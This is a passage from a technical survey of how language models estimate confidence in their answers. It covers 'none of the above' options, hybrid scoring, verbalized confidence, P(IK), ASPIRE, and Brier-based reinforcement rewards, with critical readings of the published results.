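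Averaging over orders would bring every copy back to about 0.20. That removes the position bias but leaves the probability split five ways.

Ren and colleagues want to replace the probability with an unnormalized score. A raw logit would work, because logits don't have to add up to a fixed total, so two right answers can both have high ones. But the formula in their paper is the logarithm of the letter's probability. Taking a logarithm doesn't change the order of the scores, so if nearly all the probability is divided among the letters, each right answer on the list still lowers the scores of the other right answers.

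### No right answer

The probabilities assigned to the candidates sum to one even if every candidate is wrong. When Munot removed all the correct choices from his lists, the highest probability still averaged between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the system and the dataset.

The remedy is to add "none of the above" to the list. The system never selects this option and only uses its probability to score confidence in the selected answer, as $-p(\text{none})$. Earlier work on robot planning added "an option not listed here" for a similar reason.

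### The hybrid method

Ren and colleagues combine the two ways of judging. The letters decide which candidate to keep, and a separate yes/no question decides how far to trust it:

1. Sample $n$ answers to the question and add "none of the above" to the list.
2. Ask the model for the letter of the best answer and record the probability of each letter.
3. Select the sampled answer with the highest probability, ignoring "none of the above".
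4. Show the model the question and the selected answer alone, and record the probability of "Yes".
5. Subtract the probability of "none of the above".

With $\hat{y}$ for the selected answer, the score is

$$s(x, \hat{y}) = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, \hat{y}) - p(\text{none} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_n)$$

Suppose the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.20 and 0.10, and "none of the above" 0.25. The system selects A. Asked about A alone, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.70, so the score is 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45. This matches A's original probability only by coincidence, because the method discards that number after the selection. If "none of the above" had received only 0.05, the same answer would have scored 0.65.

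The score ranges from −1 to 1, so it can rank answers but isn't a probability. Subtracting the two probabilities with equal weight is simple but has no theoretical basis, and testing on graded questions might reveal a better weight.

With four samples, the hybrid generates four answers and uses one selection prompt and one grading prompt, plus another selection prompt for each additional ordering of the answers. Sample and Eval also generates four answers but uses four grading prompts.

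### The original experiments

Most of the experiments used Google's PaLM 2 Large, with four samples per question. Ren and colleagues also tested GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), but they could not read its probability for "none of the above" because OpenAI's software returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. They had to leave out GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because the software returned no token probabilities for those models.

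The team used the 817 questions from TruthfulQA. A version of GPT-3 trained on human judgements classified the answers as true or false, and it predicts those judgements with 90% to 95% accuracy. The team also tested summarization on 1,000 Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The automatic grader for the summaries predicted human ratings with only 71% accuracy.

Besides accuracy and AUROC, they report Selective-AUC, the area under the curve that plots the accuracy of the released answers against the share of questions on which the system abstains. This is the risk-coverage curve with both axes flipped, so higher is better. For the earlier example of ten answers, the area would be 0.81, or one minus the AURC of 0.19. However, the published curves stop at 80% abstention, and the reported values are consistent with an area over that range alone. If so, a perfect system scores about 80, and a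 system that abstains at random scores about 0.8 times its accuracy.

The table gives the TruthfulQA results in percent. Each method selected its own answers, so accuracy varies too.

| Method | PaLM 2 accuracy | PaLM 2 AUROC | PaLM 2 Selective-AUC | GPT-3 accuracy | GPT-3 AUROC | GPT-3 Selective-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 48.2 | 39.8 | 33.6 | 67.2 | 40.5 | 49.8 |
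| Length-normalized likelihood | 52.8 | 50.1 | 42.2 | 67.2 | 42.1 | 50.2 |
| Sample and Select | 58.3 | 53.2 | 48.6 | 72.2 | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Sample and Select, "none of the above" | 58.1 | 72.6 | 56.6 | – | – | – |
| Sample and Eval | 59.1 | 73.8 | 58.2 | 67.8 | 48.5 | 53.3 |
| Sample and Eval, other candidates shown | 59.0 | 68.8 | 55.7 | 68.5 | 51.4 | 55.3 |
| Hybrid | 58.3 | 73.8 | 57.4 | 72.2 | 51.7 | 58.5 |
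| Hybrid, "none of the above" | 58.1 | 75.3 | 58.1 | – | – | – |

For PaLM 2, asking the model about its answers worked far better than using likelihood. The letter probabilities were almost useless for deciding when to abstain, as expected from the three faults, but using the probability of "none of the above" raised the AUROC from 53.2% to 72.6% with almost the same answers.

The case for the hybrid is much weaker. Ren and colleagues conclude that the hybrid with "none of the above" is the best method overall, but it leads the simpler Sample and Eval method by only 1.6 points of AUROC. With 817 questions, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 1.7 points, so the lead could be due to chance. On Selective-AUC, Sample and Eval is very slightly ahead (58.19 against 58.10), and it is also slightly ahead (61.8 against 61.4) when the model first criticizes and revises each candidate.

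Showing the other candidates before the yes/no question lowered PaLM 2's AUROC from 73.8% to 68.8%, whereas Kadavath and colleagues had found that showing other samples helped with short answers. Deleting the duplicates may partly explain the difference, because the prompt no longer shows how often the model gave each answer.

GPT-3 hardly benefited. None of its AUROCs was above 52%, so its self-evaluation was no better than chance at finding its errors. The hybrid had GPT-3's highest Selective-AUC, 58.5, but random abstention at its 72.2% accuracy would give about 57.8, so nearly all of the score comes from picking better answers. On the Reddit summaries, length-normalized likelihood had a higher AUROC than the hybrid (53.2% against 52.1%), and neither was much better than chance. Errors by the weaker judge would push every method's AUROC towards 50%, so this experiment is weak evidence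 about which score is best.

Another complication is that the prompt requires the model to say whether the answer is "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", while the TruthfulQA judge assesses only whether it is true. A true but vague answer may get a "No" for being uninformative and still count as correct. The probability of "Yes" is therefore a grade for general quality, and some of the model's apparent poor self-knowledge may come from this difference in criteria.

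### An option that models avoid

Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above", so that it became the right answer whenever the option it replaced had been right. Accuracy fell sharply and calibration got worse. Even their largest model chose "none of the above" much too rarely, and twenty worked examples did not fix this.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, found the same weakness in 28 later models, which reasoned before they answered. Accuracy fell by 30% to 50% when "none of the above" was the right answer, but hardly changed when that option replaced a wrong answer. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. The loss was smaller in mathematics, probably because a model can work out the answer first and then see that it is missing from the list.

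These findings are compatible with Ren and colleagues' result, because a probability can be much too low and still rank questions well. Suppose "none of the above" gets 0.02 whenever one of the candidates is right and 0.06 whenever all are wrong. A model that chooses the most likely option would never choose it, and these probabilities would be badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.04 would perfectly separate the questions with a right candidate from those without one. The hybrid is more sensitive to this bias because subtracting 0.06 from the probability of "Yes" barely changes the score. That could explain why adding the option raised AUROC by 19 points for Sample and Select but by less than two for the hybrid.

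How well a "none of the above" option works also depends on how obviously wrong the candidates are. When Munot filled his lists with choices taken at random from other questions, the three systems chose "none of the above" 93% to 100% of the time. When the lists contained articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that had not been violated in the case, the systems chose it only 7% to 37% of the time. A model's own wrong answers are more like the unviolated articles than the random choices, because the model produced them as plausible answers to the question.

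Training can make a model choose "none of the above" more often, but it can also lower accuracy on questions where that option is wrong. Tam and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions that included the option, using the model's own right and wrong answers as examples. Accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% where the option was right but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% where it was wrong, so the model had partly just learned to choose it more often.

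### Results on newer models

In *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) repeated the comparison on five models newer than PaLM 2 and GPT-3, again with four samples per question. They used TruthfulQA, 1,531 questions from MMLU and 1,000 from MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions. The models had to write their own answers, which GPT-OSS-120B then compared with the reference answers. GPT-OSS-120B was also one of the five models tested, so its results may be distorted by the shared errors that Santilli and colleagues warn about.

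This table shows the AUROC on TruthfulQA, in percent. For P(True), the model gave just one answer, without random sampling.

| Model | P(True), one answer | Length-normalized likelihood | Sample and Eval | Hybrid, "none of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70.8 | 52.7 | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.9 | 69.2 | 65.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.1 | 63.5 | 70.8 | 60.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 71.2 | 61.4 | 71.5 | 73.4 |
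| Ministral-3-3B | 57.2 | 56.5 | 58.7 | 55.6 |

On the benchmark that Ren and colleagues used, the hybrid performs worse than Sample and Eval for four of the five models, and worse than plain P(True) for three. But on the exam questions, it outperforms Sample and Eval in nine of ten cases.

The advantage over likelihood doesn't generalize, and TruthfulQA was an unusually favorable dataset for showing that likelihood fails. The hybrid with "none of the above" has a higher AUROC than length-normalized likelihood in only seven of the fifteen pairs of model and dataset. One of the two likelihood scores is the best of all nine methods in six pairs, and the hybrid with "none of the above" is the best in five. Likelihood is especially strong on the medical questions, where it wins for four of the five models.

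The benefit of "none of the above" did carry over. Adding it raised the AUROC in 26 of 30 comparisons, counting both Sample and Select and the hybrid. Accuracy barely changed. For Qwen3.5-9B on the medical questions, it raised the AUROC of Sample and Select from 48.4% to 66.8%.

Sampling more answers also made the models more accurate, with the largest model gaining the most. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 was right 65.0% of the time with one answer and 73.4% of the time when it selected from four. Selecting by likelihood instead gave 71.9%, so most of that gain did not depend on self-evaluation. The other four models gained between 0.4 and 3.2 points.

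Kapikiran and colleagues instead emphasize that small models ranked their answers about as well as large ones. The most accurate model did not have the highest AUROC on any dataset. However, this comparison uses the best of nine methods for each model and dataset, selected after the results were known, and no method was best throughout. Getting that performance in practice requires graded questions to find out which method to use.

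Later work has kept the idea of comparing an answer with its rivals more than the hybrid's exact recipe. DINCO, a method from *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), has the model write plausible alternatives to its answer and state its confidence in each. It then adjusts the confidence in the original answer, accounting for whether each alternative contradicts it and whether the alternatives repeat one another. This directly addresses the problem of several right answers, because a rewording of the same answer no longer counts as a rival. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) compared three groups of more complex methods on open-ended questions and found that hybrids did best, with DINCO one of the two strongest. DINCO also works without token probabilities, because the model writes its confidence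 as a number.

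## Asking the model to state its confidence

The most direct way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one. The model writes "85%" or "fairly likely", either with its answer or in a second turn, and a program extracts the number or converts the phrase to one. This score is called verbalized confidence. The method works with any model that returns text, including those whose providers hide the token probabilities.

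P(True) also comes from a question about the answer, but it uses the probability the model assigns to the label "True". Verbalized confidence uses only the text the model writes. Suppose that, when stating its confidence, a model gives "95" a probability of 0.5, "80" a probability of 0.3 and "60" a probability of 0.2. If the software always picks the most probable token, the verbalized confidence is 95, just as it would be if "95" had a probability of 0.99.

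A model could produce plausible percentages just by imitating people, but those percentages would reflect what people know and could be wrong about the model's own accuracy. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, point out that GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse than most people on products like 2 × 3 × 7. They therefore expected a model to need training to state its own confidence.

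### Fine-tuning on arithmetic

Lin and colleagues wrote a program that generates 21 kinds of arithmetic problem, each with easier and harder subtypes. They had the largest GPT-3 model answer 100 addition and subtraction problems of each subtype, about 10,000 in all. They then fine-tuned it to follow each answer with a percentage equal to the share of problems of that subtype it had answered correctly.

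They tested the model on two unfamiliar sets of problems. One set had questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. On these, the written percentages had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), compared with 0.337 for a fine-tuned variant of P(True) and 0.341 for always giving the same number, chosen on the training problems. The other set was multiplication and division, where the percentages scored 0.155, no better than the constant (0.153) and worse than the P(True) variant (0.117).

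The skill transferred only partly to new problems. Within each subtype of problem, all answers also had the same target confidence, whether they were right or wrong, so the model learned to estimate how hard that type of problem was for it. This estimate is closer to P(IK) than to a judgement of a particular answer. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low target because GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications.

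### Two studies of chat models

A year later, two studies asked chat models for their confidence without any fine-tuning. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) reported encouraging results in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. As a baseline, they sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common answer as the confidence score.

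The table shows some of their results for ChatGPT. The area is measured under the curve of accuracy against coverage, so higher is better.

| Score | Calibration error: TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA | Area: TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 | 0.869 | 0.752 | 0.418 |
| P(True), estimated from samples | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 | 0.826 | 0.677 | 0.384 |
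| Percentage, same reply | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 | 0.879 | 0.744 | 0.545 |
| Percentage, second turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 | 0.855 | 0.677 | 0.483 |
| Four guesses with percentages, same reply | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 | 0.896 | 0.763 | 0.455 |
| Phrase, same reply | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 | 0.884 | 0.703 | 0.503 |

Tian and colleagues concluded that such models' stated confidence is typically better calibrated than their probabilities, often with half the calibration error.

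In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reported much less encouraging results. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 70B on eight datasets covering arithmetic, commonsense, symbolic puzzles, law and ethics. When they simply asked for an answer and a confidence level, the average calibration error ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4. The average AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.63, so even GPT-4's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones not much better than chance.

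The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Tian and colleagues asked whether a model's stated confidence was better than other scores from the same model, and it can be better than those scores while still being poorly calibrated. On TruthfulQA, they found calibration errors of 0.389 for ChatGPT and 0.350 for GPT-4 with a single guess. Each is worse than the corresponding average that Xiong and colleagues report, which is 0.377 for GPT-3.5 and 0.180 for GPT-4.

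Calibration error also depends on the task. A model that writes 90% every time has a calibration error of 0.05 if it gets 85% of the answers right and 0.55 if it gets 35% right. TriviaQA tests facts that large models often know, whereas the other study's plain prompt had models answer mathematics problems without asking them to show their working. GPT-3.5 had a calibration error of 0.66 on GSM8K, which is only possible if it got most of the problems wrong while stating high confidence.

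Differences in metrics explain much of the remaining disagreement. Tian and colleagues do not report AUROC, and the area they do report, like AURC, depends on accuracy as well as ranking. On TriviaQA, replacing agreement among samples with a written percentage halved ChatGPT's calibration error but raised the area by only 0.01. On SciQ, it lowered the area slightly. The results are therefore compatible. Asking for a number made probabilities better calibrated on factual questions, but there is little evidence outside TruthfulQA that it improved the ranking.

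### Choices in the prompt

ChatGPT's calibration was worse on all three datasets when it gave its confidence percentage in a second turn instead of in the same reply. Xiong and colleagues tried asking in a separate chat session, with no sign that the answer was the model's own. This gave the most consistent improvement for GPT-4, but asking for several guesses worked best for GPT-3.5, and no prompt was best in every case.

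In Tian and colleagues' tests, asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, often lowered the calibration error considerably. With four guesses instead of one, ChatGPT's error on SciQ fell from 0.234 to 0.065 and GPT-4's from 0.201 to 0.056. This is probably because the guesses have to share the probability, which lowers the number given to the first guess. That helps an overconfident model even if confidence falls equally for right and wrong answers. For ChatGPT, the area under the curve hardly changed on SciQ and fell on TruthfulQA, so the extra guesses corrected the level of the scores more than their order.

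Phrases worked about as well as numbers. Tian and colleagues gave the model a list of phrases from "almost certain" to "almost no chance" and converted each phrase to a probability using a survey of 123 people. They also tried setting each phrase's probability to the model's accuracy on other questions where it used that phrase. This cut ChatGPT's calibration error on TruthfulQA from 0.306 to 0.125, but it requires graded questions and did not improve the area under the curve.

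A list of confidence phrases can also interfere with the task. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave seven small chat models trivia questions with a ten-phrase scale, and accuracy fell below 5% for five of them. This may be because the prompt, as printed, asks only for a rating of "the answer above" and forbids explanation. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) also used a ten-phrase scale, but avoided this problem by putting it in a separate prompt that included the model's answer.

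Reasoning before answering did little to improve these chat models' stated confidence. Tian and colleagues found no noticeable improvement in calibration. Xiong and colleagues did find one, but mostly because the models got more answers right while their confidence stayed between 80% and 100%. With reasoning, GPT-4 solved 93.6% of the GSM8K problems and gave every answer a confidence of 100%. Its calibration error was only 0.064, but because the scores were all the same, they could not be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

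Xiong and colleagues also had models rate their confidence in each step of their reasoning, then multiplied the ratings. This reduces overconfidence but gives longer solutions lower scores, as sequence likelihood does.

### Asking several times

The model can also answer the same question several times, with a confidence each time. Xiong and colleagues combine the replies by adding up the confidence behind each answer. If $\hat{y}_i$ is the $i$-th answer and $c_i$ its stated confidence, the combined score for an answer $y$ is

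$$C(y) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, \hat{y}_i = y} c_i}{\sum_{i} c_i}$$

Suppose a model answers "42" three times, with confidences of 90, 90 and 80, and "36" twice, with 90 and 80. The score for "42" is 260 / 430, or 0.605, while counting the answers gives 0.60. When the stated confidences are all similar, the formula gives nearly the same result as counting matching answers.

For GPT-4, the weighted score had a higher AUROC than the plain count on five of six datasets. But on GSM8K its AUROC was 0.41, against 0.84 for the count, and both averaged 0.669 over all six. A third method ignored the stated numbers and used only the order in which GPT-4 ranked its guesses. It had the lowest average calibration error, 0.069 against 0.120 for the count, so GPT-4's ranking was apparently more useful than the numbers it attached to its guesses.

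Repeated sampling seems to help more with reasoning models. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the average AUROC for stated confidence on mathematics was 0.713 at the smallest sampling budget and 0.814 at the largest. Combining stated confidence with agreement among the answers raised it to 0.884.

### Bunched scores

Xiong and colleagues found that most of the stated scores were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. They suggest that models imitate the way people talk about confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found similar clustering when they asked six newer models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on questions from MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. The three most common scores made up at least 78% of each model's replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values.

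To see why this is a problem for selective generation, suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives only three different scores:

| Stated score | Answers | Correct | Coverage if this is the threshold | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 19 | 20% | 5% |
| 95 | 70 | 60 | 90% | 12% |
| 80 | 10 | 5 | 100% | 16% |

A user who can tolerate a risk of 10% has to set the threshold above 95 and withhold 80% of the answers. Thresholds from 81 to 95 all release the same set of answers, and thresholds from 96 to 100 all release a smaller set. The system could also release 23 of the answers scored 95, chosen at random, for an expected risk of 10% at 43% coverage, but the score can't be used to pick the more reliable ones because it is the same for all of them.

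Recalibration doesn't solve this. Replacing the three scores with the accuracies of the answers that received them (95%, 86% and 50%) would reduce the calibration error from about 0.11 to zero, but the user would still have the same three choices. The AUROC would also stay at 0.67, more than a third of which comes from the half credit for ties.

Cacioli's small models were an extreme case. Asked to state their confidence as a percentage on 524 TriviaQA questions, they gave scores of 95 or more to 92% of their answers on average. Two of them never went below 50. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, and any ranking depended on the few answers with lower scores. But the stated confidence averaged over all seven models tracked how hard each question was. The scores therefore carried some information about difficulty, though a single score conveyed little of it.

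If the provider shows the token probabilities, a program can replace the number the model wrote with the average of all the numbers it might have written, weighted by their probabilities. For the model that might have written 95, 80 or 60, this average is 83.5. Lin and colleagues scored GPT-3 this way when they gave it worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it. With 50 examples, it was almost as well calibrated as the fine-tuned model.

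### Current models

This table shows Dai and Wang's results for the 0–100 scale, averaged over the three datasets.

| Model | Most common score | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42% of replies) | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (36%) | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51%) | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (39%) | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
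| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68%) | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (56%) | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

The AUROCs are far higher than those of the 2023 models, although the questions are different. At least one of them, Gemini's, is hard to believe, because Dai and Wang also report that Gemini was right on 79% of the answers it scored 100, which is hardly more than its overall accuracy. If the datasets are pooled, those figures limit its AUROC to about 0.57, even if it ranks all its other answers perfectly. Large differences between the datasets could explain why the reported AUROC is higher, but otherwise one of the figures must be wrong.

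Results for reasoning models are less favorable. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, measured three small models before any training for calibration. Fewer than 5% of the stated scores were below 0.5, and scores for wrong answers also clustered at high values. One of the three, Qwen3-8B, had an accuracy of 59% on mathematics and 45% on general questions. It was very overconfident, with calibration errors of 0.34 and 0.47, and its AUROCs were 0.72 and 0.66. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, report a calibration error of 0.17 for GPT-5 mini on questions about obscure facts.

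Reasoning models can be better calibrated than their counterparts without reasoning and still be overconfident, so these results are consistent with the earlier finding. In one pair from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 percentage points less accurate than GLM-4 on a set of factual questions, but its calibration error was 0.037 lower and its AUROC was 0.078 higher. On mathematics questions, GLM-4 had the higher AUROC but the worse Brier score. *Thinking Out Loud* describes a similar trade-off. Fine-tuning models on written reasoning improved their accuracy and calibration, but it may have obscured signals that help predict which answers are wrong.

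### The scale itself

The range of scores a model can choose from affects how informative its stated confidence is. Dai and Wang compared ranges using a ratio from signal detection theory that is 0 when confidence carries no information about correctness and 1 when it captures all the available information. Replacing 0–100 with 0–20 raised the ratio for every model, for example from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. They also tested these two models at higher sampling temperatures and found the same gain.

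Part of this effect may come from how the ratio is computed. Dai and Wang split the scores into high and low at 0.9 or 0.95 of the scale, which is where the scores cluster. On a scale from 0 to 5, only a 5 counts as high under either cutoff. This puts that scale at a disadvantage, and it had the lowest ratio for every model.

Other changes to the scale made the scores less useful. When the lowest permitted score was 60, the models did not spread their answers over the new range, and GPT-5.2's ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of replies fell clearly outside the range, depending on the model, and most scores were still multiples of five. Even a scale from 0 to 97 lowered the ratio slightly for every model. If the scores measured an internal quantity, lowering the top of the scale by three points should hardly matter. Dai and Wang suggest that models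 give certain numbers more often, especially 100, because those numbers are common in their training text.

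## Training a model to judge its own answers

Ordinary training never compares the confidence a model writes with how often the model is right. A set of graded questions makes it possible to add that comparison, as Lin and colleagues did when they fine-tuned GPT-3 on arithmetic. Other researchers have trained models to predict from the question alone whether they will answer correctly, to judge a finished answer, or to give a calibrated percentage confidence after reasoning.

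### Predicting success before answering

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that a model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it answers. A system that abstains when P(IK) is low avoids generating an answer it would not use. However, all answers to a question share one score, so P(IK) cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones when the model is right only some of the time.

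Kadavath and colleagues took the training labels from the model's own results. The model wrote 30 answers to each question with random sampling, and a program graded them. If 20 were right, the training set received 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". For a predicted probability $p$, the training loss on these copies is

$$-20 \log p - 10 \log (1 - p)$$

Its derivative is zero when $20/p = 10/(1-p)$, so the best prediction is $p = 20/30$. The model therefore learns a graded probability from yes-or-no labels.

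The prediction comes from an extra output called a value head, which takes the model's internal state at the last token of the question and returns one number. Training adjusts both the value head and the rest of the model. Kadavath and colleagues also tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage. They hoped that a few worked examples would then enable it to do the same on new tasks, but they saw no major gains in early experiments and kept the value head.

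These labels record whether an answer was correct, but a model can be correct without knowing the answer. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four if it picked numbers at random.

The table shows how well P(IK) transferred between tasks for the largest model, which has 52 billion parameters. A question counts as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right. The right-hand columns show results after training on the four tasks in the first four rows, so GSM8K was not a training task in either case.

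| Test questions | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA only | Brier score | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (missing last words) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

Ranking transferred better than calibration. A model trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score was more than four times as high as after training on arithmetic. On LAMBADA it gave low scores to everything, so a system with a threshold chosen on trivia would have abstained on many passages that the model could complete. Its Brier score there was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 0.5.

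Training on a wider range of tasks raised the AUROC on LAMBADA to 0.853, but those tasks included LAMBADA. GSM8K is a better test of whether variety helps on new tasks. The AUROC on GSM8K rose from 0.624 to 0.752, while the predictions went from mostly too low to too high.

P(IK) also changed sensibly when the prompt included relevant information, although the training questions came without any. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model gave a P(IK) of 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised this to 78%. On GSM8K problems, P(IK) generally rose as the prompt included more of a correct solution. Wrong solutions also raised P(IK), but by less, and solutions to other problems lowered it.

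A model could do all this just by learning which questions are hard for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different pretraining text. On TriviaQA, only model A was right on 650 questions, and only model B was right on 826. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. B's average was 0.477 on the questions that only B got right and 0.409 on those that only A got right. Each model had therefore learned something about its own knowledge in particular, but not much.

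They also trained each model to predict which questions the other would answer correctly. Model B predicted A's results as well as A did (both had an AUROC of 0.863). For B's results, B scored 0.872 and A scored 0.846. If another model can do about as well, P(IK) probably measures mostly the difficulty of the question.

### Learning to grade a finished answer

In *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023) present ASPIRE, a method that trains a model to judge a particular answer. The usual P(True) prompt was nearly useless on the models they tested, GPT-2 and Meta's OPT. With that prompt, OPT-30B had an AUROC of 51.3% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage.

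ASPIRE has three stages:

1. Tune the model for the task. The model's own parameters stay fixed, and training adjusts only a "soft prompt", which is a block of 50 vectors placed in front of the question. The vectors take the place of words but need not correspond to any.
2. Collect answers. The tuned model produces ten high-probability answers to each training question. A program compares them with the reference answer and labels an answer correct if its ROUGE-L score is above 0.9.
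3. Train the judge. A second soft prompt follows the question and the answer, and training adjusts it so that the model predicts the word "correct" or "wrong" as appropriate.

The first soft prompt stays fixed during the third stage, so learning to judge can't change the answers. The choice of training answers also matters, because the judge has to recognize mistakes the model would make, which are wrong answers with a high probability. When Chen and colleagues instead sampled the training answers at a high temperature, which produces more unlikely ones, the AUROC on CoQA was about two points lower.

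The final confidence score combines the judgement with the length-normalized likelihood of the answer:

$$s(x, \hat{y}) = (1 - \alpha) \log \bar{p}(\hat{y} \mid x) + \alpha \log P(\text{correct} \mid x, \hat{y})$$

Here $P(\text{correct} \mid x, \hat{y})$ is the counterpart of P(True), with "correct" and "wrong" as the labels. Chen and colleagues set the weight $\alpha$ to 0.25 after trying several values on TriviaQA.

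The table gives the AUROC in percent for OPT-2.7B after the first stage. All the methods score the same set of answers. Semantic entropy measures how much the sampled answers vary in meaning.

| Confidence score | CoQA | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 51.01 | 56.27 | 49.48 |
| Length-normalized likelihood | 74.23 | 81.74 | 75.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 74.61 | 81.55 | 76.53 |
| Learned judgement alone | 76.08 | 76.39 | 79.48 |
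| ASPIRE (judgement and likelihood) | 80.25 | 84.44 | 82.60 |

On CoQA, ASPIRE improves on semantic entropy, the best of the other methods, by 5.6 points. It also takes less compute, because it generates one answer and runs a short extra step, while semantic entropy samples several answers. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the risk falls from 8.8% to 7.4%.

The learned judgement accounts for only part of the score's performance. Without likelihood, it scores 1.5 points higher than semantic entropy on CoQA but more than five points lower than plain likelihood on TriviaQA. Combining the judgement with likelihood works better than using either alone on all three datasets, so the two apparently contain different information.

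Google's announcement of the method, *Introducing ASPIRE for selective prediction in LLMs* (Chen and Yoon, 2024), reports a much larger improvement in AUROC on CoQA, from 51.3% to 80.3% "compared to the baselines". It doesn't name the baseline, but 51.3% matches the result for P(True) on OPT-30B without any tuning. Those two results differ in model, tuning and scoring method. The rise from 74.61% to 80.25% is the fairer measure because it compares ASPIRE with the best alternative on the same answers from the same tuned model.

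Even that figure may be somewhat too high. ROUGE-L graded both the training and the test answers, though with a lower cut-off of 0.7 for the test answers. The judge could therefore score better by learning to predict ROUGE-L's mistakes, such as rejecting a correct answer in unusual wording. Semantic entropy was not trained on ROUGE-L's grades, so it could not gain in this way. Santilli and colleagues found that ROUGE-L and likelihood both favor short answers, which is a further reason for caution because likelihood is part of the ASPIRE score.

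The method also needs a lot of data. The results above used 50,000 training questions per dataset. With 1,000, the AUROC on CoQA was 67.0%, lower than the 71.0% for semantic entropy with the untuned model. With 10,000, it was 78.3%. The largest model that Chen and colleagues trained had 2.7 billion parameters, and both model families are several years old, so the results are weak evidence of how much a current model would gain.

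### Rewarding honest confidence

ASPIRE takes its score from token probabilities. Reinforcement learning can instead train the confidence that a model states in its reply. A program gives each response a reward, and training makes responses with high rewards more likely. Developers commonly train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Under this rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know", and the stated confidence doesn't affect the reward.

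Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model write an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The subtracted term is the Brier score for a single answer. At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer receives a reward of 0.99 and a wrong one receives −0.81. At a confidence of 0.5, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25.

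To see why this favors honesty, suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\,\big(1 - (1-q)^2\big) - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

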